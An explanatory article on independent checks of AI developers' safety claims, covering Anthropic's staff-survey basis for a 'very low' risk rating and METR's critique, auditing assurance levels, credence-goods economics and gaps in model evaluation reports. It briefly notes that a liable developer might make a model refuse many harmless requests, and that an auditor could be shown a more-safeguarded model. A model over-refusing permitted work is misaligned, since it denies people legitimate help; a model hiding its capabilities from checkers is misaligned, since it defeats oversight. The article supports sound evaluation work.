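# Independent verification of AI safety claims as a public good

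## Safety claims, in-house testing and outside checks

Independent verification of AI safety claims means having people outside an AI company check whether what the company says about the safety of its products is true. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish many such claims, including what a model can and can't do, which requests a filter will block, and how staff watch for misbehaviour. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from the companies' own tests. A few nonprofits, government institutes and private firms check some of this evidence, much as accountants check a company's books and laboratories check electrical goods, but with fewer settled rules and usually less access.

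### From a staff survey to "very low"

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was "very low". The report covers the company's activities as a whole. The concern is that AI able to do researchers' work, especially the work of AI researchers, could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or make AI advance faster than the methods that keep it under control.

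Anthropic's threshold for this risk was a model that can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company, working remotely. Its automated tests can show that a model is below the threshold only if the model fails them. In the system card for Opus 4.6 (the document of test results released with a model), Anthropic reported that most of these tests could no longer show this. In one of them, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of an expert's work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools.

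The remaining evidence was a survey of sixteen Anthropic technical staff. They were asked whether three months of better scaffolding and tooling would be more than 50% likely to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the last five, several of whom had given other survey answers that seemed inconsistent with these. It concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model's abilities. The system card gives the result as 0 of 16. The risk report says "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and omits the five original answers, which are in the system card.

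Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that its argument was "more tenuous than for any previous model". But that caveat does not appear in the risk report's summary table, where the entry for this risk is just "very low".

Many people have to act on those two words, or similar ones. A business customer deciding whether to build on the model can't survey Anthropic's staff. Insurers have so little information that some exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether. Regulators also read these documents, and Anthropic notes that the risk report may serve some regulatory requirements. Lawmakers are not much better placed. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic in 2026 to ask whether the three security incidents it had reported after reviewing 141,006 test runs were the only ones. Anthropic had done the counting itself, so the office had nobody else to ask.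 Members of the public carry some of the risk without having bought or signed anything.

### Who counts as a checker

A safety claim, such as "very low", is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or practice meets some standard of safety or security. An in-house evaluation, such as the survey, is a company's test of a model or safeguard it built. A checker is a person or body outside the developer that tests a safety claim and reports a verdict. Anthropic lists three checkers that have tested its models: two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

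That definition counts only outside reviewers as checkers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with two reviews, one by Anthropic colleagues and one by METR, and only METR was a checker. For a later risk report, Anthropic gave an instance of its own model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it write a review, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but it gives an outsider who doubts the company no separate reason to believe the result, since the company built the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the later report but did not use it, according to the commentator thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

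### What checkers do

People use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely for several different jobs.

Replication is repeating a test, with the same method or a different one, to see whether the result holds. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research; METR ran tests of its own, and Anthropic reported that they were consistent with this conclusion. (That sentence about METR's results is Anthropic's, which is a reminder that replication helps outsiders only as far as they can see it.)

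In a review of the developer's reasoning, reviewers take the tests as they are and assess whether they support the conclusion. METR did this for the "very low" claim, as described below.

In an audit against a standard, the auditor gathers evidence on whether a company followed a written rule. For example, an auditor might check a developer's decision records to see whether staff completed the company's own release checklist before a launch. Several large AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

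Certification is a checker's public judgement that a product or company meets a stated standard. For example, Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, allows its mark on electrical appliances that pass its tests. Shoppers don't need to read the test results, as long as the standard is a good one.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) endorses Anthropic's conclusion but rejects the argument for it. Anthropic had privately shared its staff survey questions with METR, and on the crucial question the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even sixteen such answers could not establish that the risk was very low. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied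 higher risk, and that the question appeared in a table with a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

The count was also inaccurate, because one of the five people Anthropic contacted again had never directly answered the question. METR (2026), summarising the original version of its review, described this as counting a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that fifteen people were below 50% after follow-up and one hadn't answered.

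METR added that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It was persuaded by its own evaluations of the model and by months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was substantially automating any risky field of science.

A careful reader could have found some of this without METR's access. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, worked from the published system card and objected that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey. The card included the five revised answers, but not the list of possible answers or the missing response.

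### How much rests on the company's word

METR had more access than the blogger, but it also had to trust Anthropic on some points. A January 2026 proposal for "frontier AI auditing" sets out a scale for such differences in access and trust. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. In its definition of auditing, third parties use deep and secure access to non-public information to rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. This is broader than the audit against a standard described above, because it also includes replication and the review of reasoning.

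The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor can examine something they had to take on trust at the level below.

| Level | Time and access | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of a system and sees a limited set of internal information. | Most of the company's statements about itself, including what it says about systems the auditor never sees |
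| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least. The auditor reads internal safety documents, interviews staff and reruns a sample of the in-house evaluations. | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine any system or decision. | That the monitoring works and nobody has mounted a very sophisticated deception |
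| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous. Several teams make unannounced inspections, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the computing hardware. | Very little, mainly that nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers |

The lower two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch errors and sloppiness but are poor at catching fraud. They are also the only levels achievable for now, since the proposal describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible today. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

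According to the proposal, METR's review of the 2025 pilot report was among the first AAL-1 audits. The review of the staff survey shows how the levels differ in practice. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees to change their answers, but it had received only summaries of the conversations with them. An AAL-2 auditor, with access to staff, could have asked the employees whether they had been pressed.

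### Confidence as a product

Safety research produces a safer system or a new method for making one. Verification gives outsiders justified confidence that a safety claim is true or false, so it also succeeds when it shows a claim to be false. Confidence alone is not enough, since advertising can produce that too. METR's work on the survey was verification, and it did not make Claude Opus 4.6 any safer.

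A single experiment can both improve a safeguard and produce evidence of how well it works. Suppose a team of specialists spends a month trying to get weapons instructions past a model's filter, and the developer repairs every hole they find. The filter improves by the same amount whoever employs the specialists. The month also produces evidence that skilled people tried hard and had limited success, but the value of that evidence to an outsider depends heavily on who they were. If they work for the developer, the outsider has to wonder whether they tried as hard as they could and whether the developer would have disclosed a bad result, even though the logs and numbers might be identical to those from an independent team.

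Companies that hire outside reviewers also need to leave them free to report what they find. When METR reviewed the risk report in the spring of 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't veto or redact anything, and the published review was unflattering, but readers can't tell whether a harsher one would have been published intact. METR partly addressed this problem by securing permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared.

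Such terms were evidently negotiated. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies tried to control what outside evaluators published, and that OpenAI defended cuts as protection for confidential information. Anthropic announced different terms for METR in October. According to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto METR's risk assessments and can require redactions only in predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) discusses whether the company's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

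The two kinds of work do overlap. Inventing a better test is research, whoever does it, and checkers badly need better tests. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR's advice on the survey (to offer an answer such as "<1% chance", ask more people and word the questions neutrally) would improve Anthropic's in-house evaluation as much as it would improve an outsider's check of that evaluation. Checkers who find flaws also often get them fixed. The British and American government institutes have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them, which made the models safer.

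It's more useful to sort what the work produces than the people or projects involved. If the developer had done exactly the same work itself and got the same results, the repaired filter and the better test would still exist. But outsiders would have less reason to believe the results, and that additional reason is what verification supplies.

That part, once published, is a public good in the economist's sense, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily keep non-payers out. An insurer who reads METR's review on the web takes nothing away from a hospital that reads it the next day, and neither has to pay METR. A test result can have the first property without the second. If a consultancy tests a model for one bank under a confidentiality agreement, a thousand other firms could use its verdict at no extra cost, but the agreement keeps them from seeing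 it, so each must commission its own test or go without. Going without is worse here than in most markets because AI safety is largely a credence good, meaning buyers can't judge its quality even after using it.

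## Why outsiders cannot judge safety for themselves

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as repairs, which buyers often can't judge even afterward. A driver whose car runs again after a $900 repair still doesn't know whether a $50 repair would have been enough.

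An AI model has features of search, experience and credence goods. A company can read the price before it signs up, and a week of use will show how fast the model is and how well it writes. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) notes that reliability and the eventual cost of errors are often hard to observe even after use. Safety is even harder to observe. A law firm that has used a model for a year without trouble has learned nothing about whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent, because nobody at the firm has asked it to. The firm also can't see whether the developer's staff read the conversations that their filters flag.

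Sellers take account of how little a buyer knows. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe an experiment in which researchers took 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, as Greeks from out of town or as foreigners. Drivers took both kinds of stranger on longer detours than the locals. They overcharged foreigners, who were the least likely to know the tariff, on 23% of rides, against 6% for Greek passengers. (So most drivers charged even the foreigners correctly, although they would never see them again.)

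### How hidden quality shrinks a market

George Akerlof showed in 1970 that buyers' ignorance can drive good products out of a market. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a good used car and $20 for a bad one (a "lemon"), and owners of good cars won't sell for less than $70. Buyers can't tell the two apart, so they will offer at most the average value. If one car in five is a lemon, that is $84, and all the cars sell. If half are lemons, it is $60, and the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers soon work out that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $20. No good cars are sold, even though each is worth $30 more to a buyer than to its owner. With many grades of quality, the market shrinks in steps. Whenever the sellers of the best remaining cars leave, average quality falls, which lowers the price and drives out the next-best sellers.

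A developer that spends heavily on safeguards has to recover the money from customers who can't tell its product from a careless rival's. Akerlof described the same problem for sellers of good used cars. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies his argument to AI systems and tests how well buyers cope. The study's 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin lesion cancerous. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgement or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

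Participants learned after every decision whether it had been correct, yet their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved. They overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

An incomplete label helped when there were fewer lemons. Some groups could see an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. With three or six lemons, these participants earned the equivalent of about one more correct answer in ten. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In that case, three of the four systems with a high score were lemons, so even someone who read the label carefully would usually have picked a lemon.

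The researchers kept prices fixed, so the study couldn't show good sellers leaving. The design also favored buyers, who got immediate feedback on every answer, which nobody gets about a safeguard against a catastrophe, and who could trust the labels because the researchers had no reason to falsify them.

### Two meanings of "credence good"

Economists use the term in two senses, and Kerschbamer and Sutter treat the resulting literatures as more or less separate. In what might be called the diagnosis sense, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A patient can tell that the pain has gone but not whether a cheaper treatment would have worked. In the hidden-attribute sense, buyers know what they want and can't observe whether they got it, even afterwards. Somebody who pays extra for organic carrots can't taste how the farmer grew them. (Some of this second literature is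 about activists who supply the missing information.)

The hidden-attribute sense better fits most of what outsiders want to know about AI safety. A hospital knows it wants a model that won't deceive its staff or leak patients' records, just as the carrot buyer knows they want carrots without pesticides, but neither can check by looking at the product.

But in the diagnosis sense, unlike in the carrot example, the seller also decides how much of the hidden quality is necessary. An AI developer tests its model, judges how dangerous it is and chooses how much protection to apply. Anthropic's "very low" was such a diagnosis. If a developer underestimates the danger, the safeguards will be too weak even if they all work as described, and a customer who knows only that they are in place won't notice the problem.

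So AI safety has both problems. Only the diagnosis problem has a worked-out model and a large experiment behind it, and much of what follows relies on these. They make the buyer's position look somewhat better than it is in AI safety, since the buyer in the model at least finds out afterwards whether the car works.

### A seller who both diagnoses and repairs

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) combines scattered earlier results into one model. A customer has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment will fix, or a major one, which needs an expensive treatment. The expensive treatment also fixes minor problems. Only the seller can tell which problem the customer has.

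The seller can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment is giving the cheap treatment to somebody who needs the expensive one; in AI, this would be releasing a dangerous model with light safeguards. Overtreatment is the reverse, such as giving a harmless model filters so strict that it won't discuss school chemistry. Overcharging is billing for the expensive treatment but delivering the cheap one, as when a developer advertises round-the-clock monitoring that it doesn't do. Only undertreatment leaves the customer's problem unsolved, so a satisfied customer may still have paid for something that was unnecessary or never happened.

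Two rules can restrain the seller. Liability requires the seller to provide a treatment that is good enough. Verifiability means the buyer can see and prove which treatment was delivered, so the seller can't charge for a different one.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment whose numbers make it easy to see what the rules do. Half of buyers need high quality and half need low. A sufficient treatment is worth 10 to the buyer and an insufficient one is worth nothing. High quality costs the seller 6 and low quality costs 2. The seller posts a whole-number price for each, and the buyer decides whether to trade before either of them knows what the buyer needs. If they don't trade, each gets 1.6.

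An honest seller would have an average cost of 4, so each trade would create 10 − 4 = 6 to share, well above the 3.2 the two get by staying apart. Whether they can reach this outcome depends on the rules.

When neither rule applies, the seller always delivers low quality, which is cheaper, and charges the high price. The buyer foresees this. The treatment will work half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and the buyer will enter only if 5 minus the high price is at least 1.6. The highest whole-number price that satisfies this is 3, but the seller would then earn 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 from not trading. No price suits both sides, so there should be no trade, and an honest seller loses as much from the buyer's suspicion as a dishonest one.

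With liability only, the seller must deliver high quality to buyers who need it. Everyone else gets low quality but still pays the high price, because nobody can see the difference. The buyer is now certain of a treatment worth 10 and will pay up to 8. The seller earns 8 − 4 = 4 on average and the buyer gets 2. Half of all buyers are overcharged, but they expect this when they agree to the price, and every worthwhile trade still takes place.

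Under verifiability alone, the seller can undertreat but must charge for the treatment delivered. Buyers therefore look at the seller's profit on each treatment. If the prices are 6 for low quality and 10 for high, the seller earns 4 either way and gains nothing from a false diagnosis. The buyer pays 8 on average for a treatment worth 10, so the buyer enters the market. If the prices are 6 and 8, the seller earns 4 on low quality and only 2 on high, so a wary buyer will expect low quality and stay away. Sellers are likely to foresee this and post prices of 6 and 10.

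In theory, then, either rule should take the market from no trade to full trade. The verifiability result is more fragile because it assumes that sellers who earn the same either way will choose to be honest, and that buyers know sellers' costs and so can recognise honest prices. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, discuss a later model in which sellers' costs differ and buyers can't see them. Full honesty breaks down in that model because some sellers profit by copying the prices of others. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, study a market in which customers differ in patience and search costs, and only the customers know these differences. They conclude that such a market has no fraud-free equilibrium.

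AI developers don't offer honest prices such as 6 and 10. A customer generally pays the same for a model's output whether its developer spent a great deal or very little on safeguards. In the economic model, a seller who charges a single price always earns 4 more by delivering low quality, even if the buyer can see what the seller delivered.

### The experiment

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 students, who played for money over 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. The 16 conditions covered every combination of four factors, each present or absent: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before).

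The baseline market had no competition or reputation, and each buyer faced one randomly chosen seller per round. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved, measured from what they would have had by never trading. Undertreatment is the share of buyers needing high quality who traded and got low quality.

| Rule | Predicted trade | Actual trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Buyer's average earnings |
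|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability only | Full | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability only | Full | 82% | 84% | Ruled out | 2.12 |
| Both | Full | 82% | 81% | Ruled out | 2.37 |

The market with neither rule did better than the theory predicted. About 27% of its sellers provided the appropriate quality in every round, though they could have cheated without penalty. Still, buyers in both markets without liability earned less on average than the 1.6 they could have earned by staying out. They learned this slowly, trading again in the next round 32% of the time after being undertreated, compared with 57% after a sufficient treatment.

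Liability worked almost exactly as predicted, but verifiability hardly worked at all. The immediate reason is that sellers didn't post honest prices, which would give them the same profit on both treatments. Only about 4% of price pairs did this, while around 95% made low quality more profitable. The most popular pair, 6 and 8, gave the seller 2 more for undertreating, though it looks fair because the buyer and an honest seller would each earn 3 on average.

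Even when sellers did post equal-profit prices, they often gave buyers the wrong treatment, overtreating about 40% of those who needed low quality. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this was because some people dislike earning less than the person they're dealing with. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller makes 2 from either treatment, whereas a buyer with a minor problem makes 6 if treated properly and 2 if overtreated. A seller who resents the gap can therefore close it by overtreating, at no loss to themselves. Liability gives such motives less influence, because it rules out undertreatment whatever the seller feels.

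Without liability or verifiability, competition and reputation each increased trade but did not reduce undertreatment. Competition raised trade to 73%, mostly by pushing down prices, but undertreatment also rose to 73% and efficiency was just 13%. Reputation raised trade to 63% and left undertreatment at 56%, so buyers trusted sellers more even though sellers were no more trustworthy. Verifiability worked better when competition and reputation were both added, with efficiency reaching 46% and undertreatment falling to 36%. The corresponding market with liability instead of verifiability was 96% efficient.

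Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, reran the game online with the same costs and values. About 300 people played each role, sellers competed, and there was a single round under each rule. About two-thirds of buyers entered the market with neither rule, and the share was about the same with verifiability and nearly 80% with liability. In another version, an AI model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) played the seller. Without either rule, people were less willing to deal with the AI than with a human, but under liability they entered equally often with both. That fits the earlier finding, because buyers who know the treatment will be sufficient have less need to worry about who is selling it.

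### What buyers could verify

In this literature, "verifiability" means being able to see which treatment was delivered, but not whether it was the right one. Kerschbamer and Sutter write that verifiability concerns inputs, while liability requires somebody to be able to verify outcomes. The finding that verifiability didn't help is therefore not necessarily bad news for outside checks on AI.

For AI, checking an input would mean confirming that a developer runs the filter it describes, or that it surveyed sixteen staff members. Checking adequacy would mean finding out whether the filter stops skilled attackers, or whether sixteen answers can support the words "very low". METR's objection to the survey was about adequacy, since nobody doubted that the survey had taken place.

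The experiment had no condition in which a third party told buyers whether the treatment would be sufficient, so it can't show how well such a check would work, but the model can be used to predict its effect. Suppose a reliable checker tells the buyer before payment whether the treatment is sufficient, and the buyer can refuse to pay if it isn't. A seller who undertreats then spends 2 and gets nothing, while one who provides high quality at a price of 8 earns 2, so the seller does what liability would have required. Compared with a market in which nobody trades, the check would be worth having at any cost up to 2.8 per trade, because honest trade creates 6 and staying apart yields 3.2.

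That result holds only if the buyer can refuse the treatment after the diagnosis, which the original model assumes is impossible. It also requires a reliable checker, and checkers have their own incentives.

The experiment does count against audits that only confirm that a company did what it said it would do. Such audits make overcharging harder, but overcharging was not the main source of waste. Sellers can also fake the inputs that auditors check. Kerschbamer and Sutter mention that a mechanic asked to show the old parts could show parts from another car. Similarly, an AI developer could give an auditor a version of its model with more safeguards than the one customers use.

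Liability worked perfectly in the laboratory because the rules of the game removed the option to undertreat. Real liability comes later, through courts, and somebody has to prove that the service was inadequate. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that a treatment can fail through bad luck, so failure doesn't prove that the seller cheated. A repaired car, for example, may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason or because its owner neglected it. They conclude that liability might work better in theory than in practice. Similar disputes would arise if an AI system contributed to a cyberattack, with a developer, a business customer and a criminal all partly responsible. A court would need evidence about whether the safeguards had been adequate, and an earlier outside check is one of the few places such evidence could come from, so checking would complement liability rather than replace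 it.

Customers of ordinary experts can also protect themselves by getting a second opinion. In a laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, letting buyers consult a second expert reduced overtreatment, but it made the market more efficient only when the consultation was cheap. A driver can take the car to another garage, but somebody who doubts a developer's account of its internal monitoring can't do the same, because a second expert can examine only what the developer chooses to show.

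### Where the analogy strains

The most serious difference between AI and car repair is that AI may hurt someone other than the customer. In the model, undertreated buyers lose their own money, so they become suspicious and stay away, which is wasteful but limits the damage. If the buyer instead gets the full value of 10 from either treatment, and a bystander loses 10 whenever the seller undertreats, the buyer will willingly pay 8. The seller delivers low quality at a cost of 2 and keeps 6, the buyer keeps 2, and the bystander loses 5 on average. Together they end up with 3, slightly less than the 3.2 they would have had without trading.

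When an AI product's harms fall on the public, as when it helps someone build a biological weapon, customers may have no reason to judge its safety. They all keep buying without complaint, so the market doesn't shrink, which would be the warning sign in Akerlof's model. Strong sales are therefore no evidence that customers have judged the product safe. The model applies much better to harms that fall on customers, such as leaked records or bad medical advice.

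Liability to bystanders could in principle make the seller care about them, but a company can't pay more compensation than its assets and insurance cover. The law is also unsettled. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI and non-contractual liability, meaning liability to people with whom a company has no contract, but withdrew it in October 2025, as *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) records.

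The model also fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the seller knows the truth. Diagnosis is free and always correct, and the only question is whether the seller acts on it honestly. AI developers often don't know how dangerous their systems are. Anthropic was in this position when it turned to its staff survey, and nobody there had a hidden figure that an outsider could have obtained.

With this kind of uncertainty, the credence problem remains, but experts are tempted to search less carefully rather than to lie. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky in which a correct diagnosis takes effort and customers can't see whether the expert made any. If every expert worked hard, customers would have no reason to seek second opinions, but without second opinions, experts would have no reason to work hard. At best, the market leads some experts to make the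 effort some of the time. A developer in this position can sincerely report that it found no evidence of danger, but readers need to know how hard it searched.

Customers in that model protect themselves by looking for two experts who agree. This works because there are infinitely many possible diagnoses, so two experts who were guessing would never agree. Two experts are much more likely to both guess "low risk", so their agreement on that verdict is weaker evidence that either did the work.

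Stronger liability could also have side effects. Dulleck and colleagues note that experts who can be sued and are unsure of their diagnosis have an incentive to overtreat. Similarly, a liable AI developer that can't tell which requests are dangerous might refuse many harmless ones.

Some safety failures are easy to see. People post transcripts when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and researchers publish ways around filters. To that extent, safety is an experience good, at least for the public as a whole, because one person's bad experience can inform everybody else. METR relied partly on this public experience when it endorsed the "very low" assessment.

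A system's track record is good evidence about failures that are frequent and easy to trace to the model, but poor evidence about rare disasters. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the figure is 99%. An outsider would therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about which of the two systems they had been living with, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Developers also replace their models far more often than once a decade, so much of the record would cover systems that nobody uses any more.

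## What an outside check adds to the same work done in-house

A track record without disasters can't settle whether a rare disaster is likely, so outsiders depend mostly on test reports. How much they should believe a favorable report depends on what they would have read if the test had gone badly. If that report would have been just as reassuring, the favorable one shouldn't change anyone's mind.

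### The same test with different publishers

Suppose an insurer is 70% confident that a developer's safeguards are adequate, and a team of specialists is about to test them. The test passes 95% of adequate safeguards and 30% of inadequate ones.

Suppose first that outsiders run the test and publish whatever they find. The probability that the safeguards are adequate and pass is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The probability that they are inadequate and pass is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. So if the insurer sees a pass, the chance that the safeguards are adequate is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.09), or 88%.

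Now suppose the developer's own staff run the same test. They publish good results as they stand. When a result is bad, they look for what went wrong, as most people would. They may suspect that the graders were too strict or the attackers had unrealistic advantages, so they change the setup and try again. Five-sevenths of the initial failures end up as published passes. Inadequate safeguards now get a published pass 80% of the time (the 30% that passed at first, plus five-sevenths of the 70% that failed), and adequate ones get it 99% of the time. A published pass should therefore raise the insurer's confidence only to 74%.

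| | Outsiders publish | Developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a published pass if the safeguards are adequate | 95% | 99% |
| Chance of a published pass if they are inadequate | 30% | 80% |
| Insurer's confidence after a published pass | 88% | 74% |
| Insurer's confidence after a published failure | 14% | 14% |
| Chance that the insurer reads about a failure | 24.5% | 7% |

A published failure is equally bad news whether it comes from the developer or an outside checker, because the developer has no reason to invent one. But the insurer hears about fewer failures from the developer. An insurer that wants to be 80% sure before writing a policy can therefore act on a pass from an outside checker, but never on one from the developer.

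Nobody in this example has to lie, and the staff may sincerely believe every retest was justified. A developer that published all its failures would deserve 88%, but the insurer can't tell that developer from the others, so that developer's passes are worth 74% too. The developer is in the same position as the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's market.

### Why outsiders can't read much into silence

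Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981 of a well-known economic argument that this problem should solve itself. Suppose five developers have safeguards that stop 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of attacks, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If they all keep quiet, customers will assume the average, 50%, so the developers at 70% and 90% gain by disclosing. The remaining three average 30%, so the one at 50% discloses too. The last two average 20%, so the one at 30% also discloses. Only the developer at 10% has nothing to gain by disclosing, and customers can infer from its silence that its safeguards are the worst.

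If customers treated every missing AI safety result as a bad one, developers would publish all their results to avoid suspicion, and outside checks would be largely unnecessary.

The argument's most important condition is that a seller can withhold information but can't misstate it. Grossman was writing about statements that buyers can verify after the sale, which buyers of a credence good can't do. If a developer whose safeguards stop 10% of attacks can announce 90% without anybody finding out, then a developer whose safeguards do stop 90% gains nothing by announcing its true figure, and the process never starts.

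Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers have no information to disclose, sellers with bad news can hide among them. Similarly, someone who finds no result for a particular danger in a system card can't tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test. Developers also sometimes have good reasons to keep a result private, so its absence might reflect ordinary caution rather than bad news. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

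Customers also have to draw the right conclusion from a developer's silence and care about it. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players tended not to be suspicious enough when they saw that somebody had withheld a number. And customers who won't suffer from a disaster have little reason to punish a developer for saying nothing about it.

So the argument fails for AI safety as things stand, but it also suggests what checkers could change. Once a trusted outsider can confirm the figure of 90%, the developer at 90% has a reason to invite one in, and refusing a check starts to look bad. Something like this may have begun in September 2026. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recount, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive followed,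 and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. (Expressing support is much cheaper than passing a test, so this is weak evidence that the process will continue.)

Outside checkers can also help when a company has to keep some material secret. Anthropic describes its arrangement with evaluators as a way to let them see what it can't publish and then share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

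### What developers' own reports leave out

Outsiders can't count the bad results that developers didn't publish, but they can check whether developers' reports would let a reader notice that results are missing. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently, then all three settled disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

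Of STREAM's 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented one in the Claude report met 11 of 23. OpenAI's reporting met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. One of these is that developers should say what result would have overturned their conclusion. This relates closely to the weak point in the insurer's example, because staff who have said in advance what counts as a failure find it harder to explain one away. OpenAI, for instance, didn't say what score would have put o3 over its high-risk threshold. It reported that the model matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, and judged it close to the threshold but still below it.

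Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is too favourable to the model.

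A test format chosen in good faith can hide as much as one chosen to mislead. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's makers later ran both models in the format they recommend, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. They hadn't published that recommendation when OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can hardly have been avoiding it, but readers of the report still couldn't see that o3 had improved on o1.

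Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model at 0.21, whereas METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that the two scores weren't directly comparable, so effort doesn't explain the whole gap. Google DeepMind once reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, which gave its model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and published the less comforting result, about 0.72, without an outsider making it do so.

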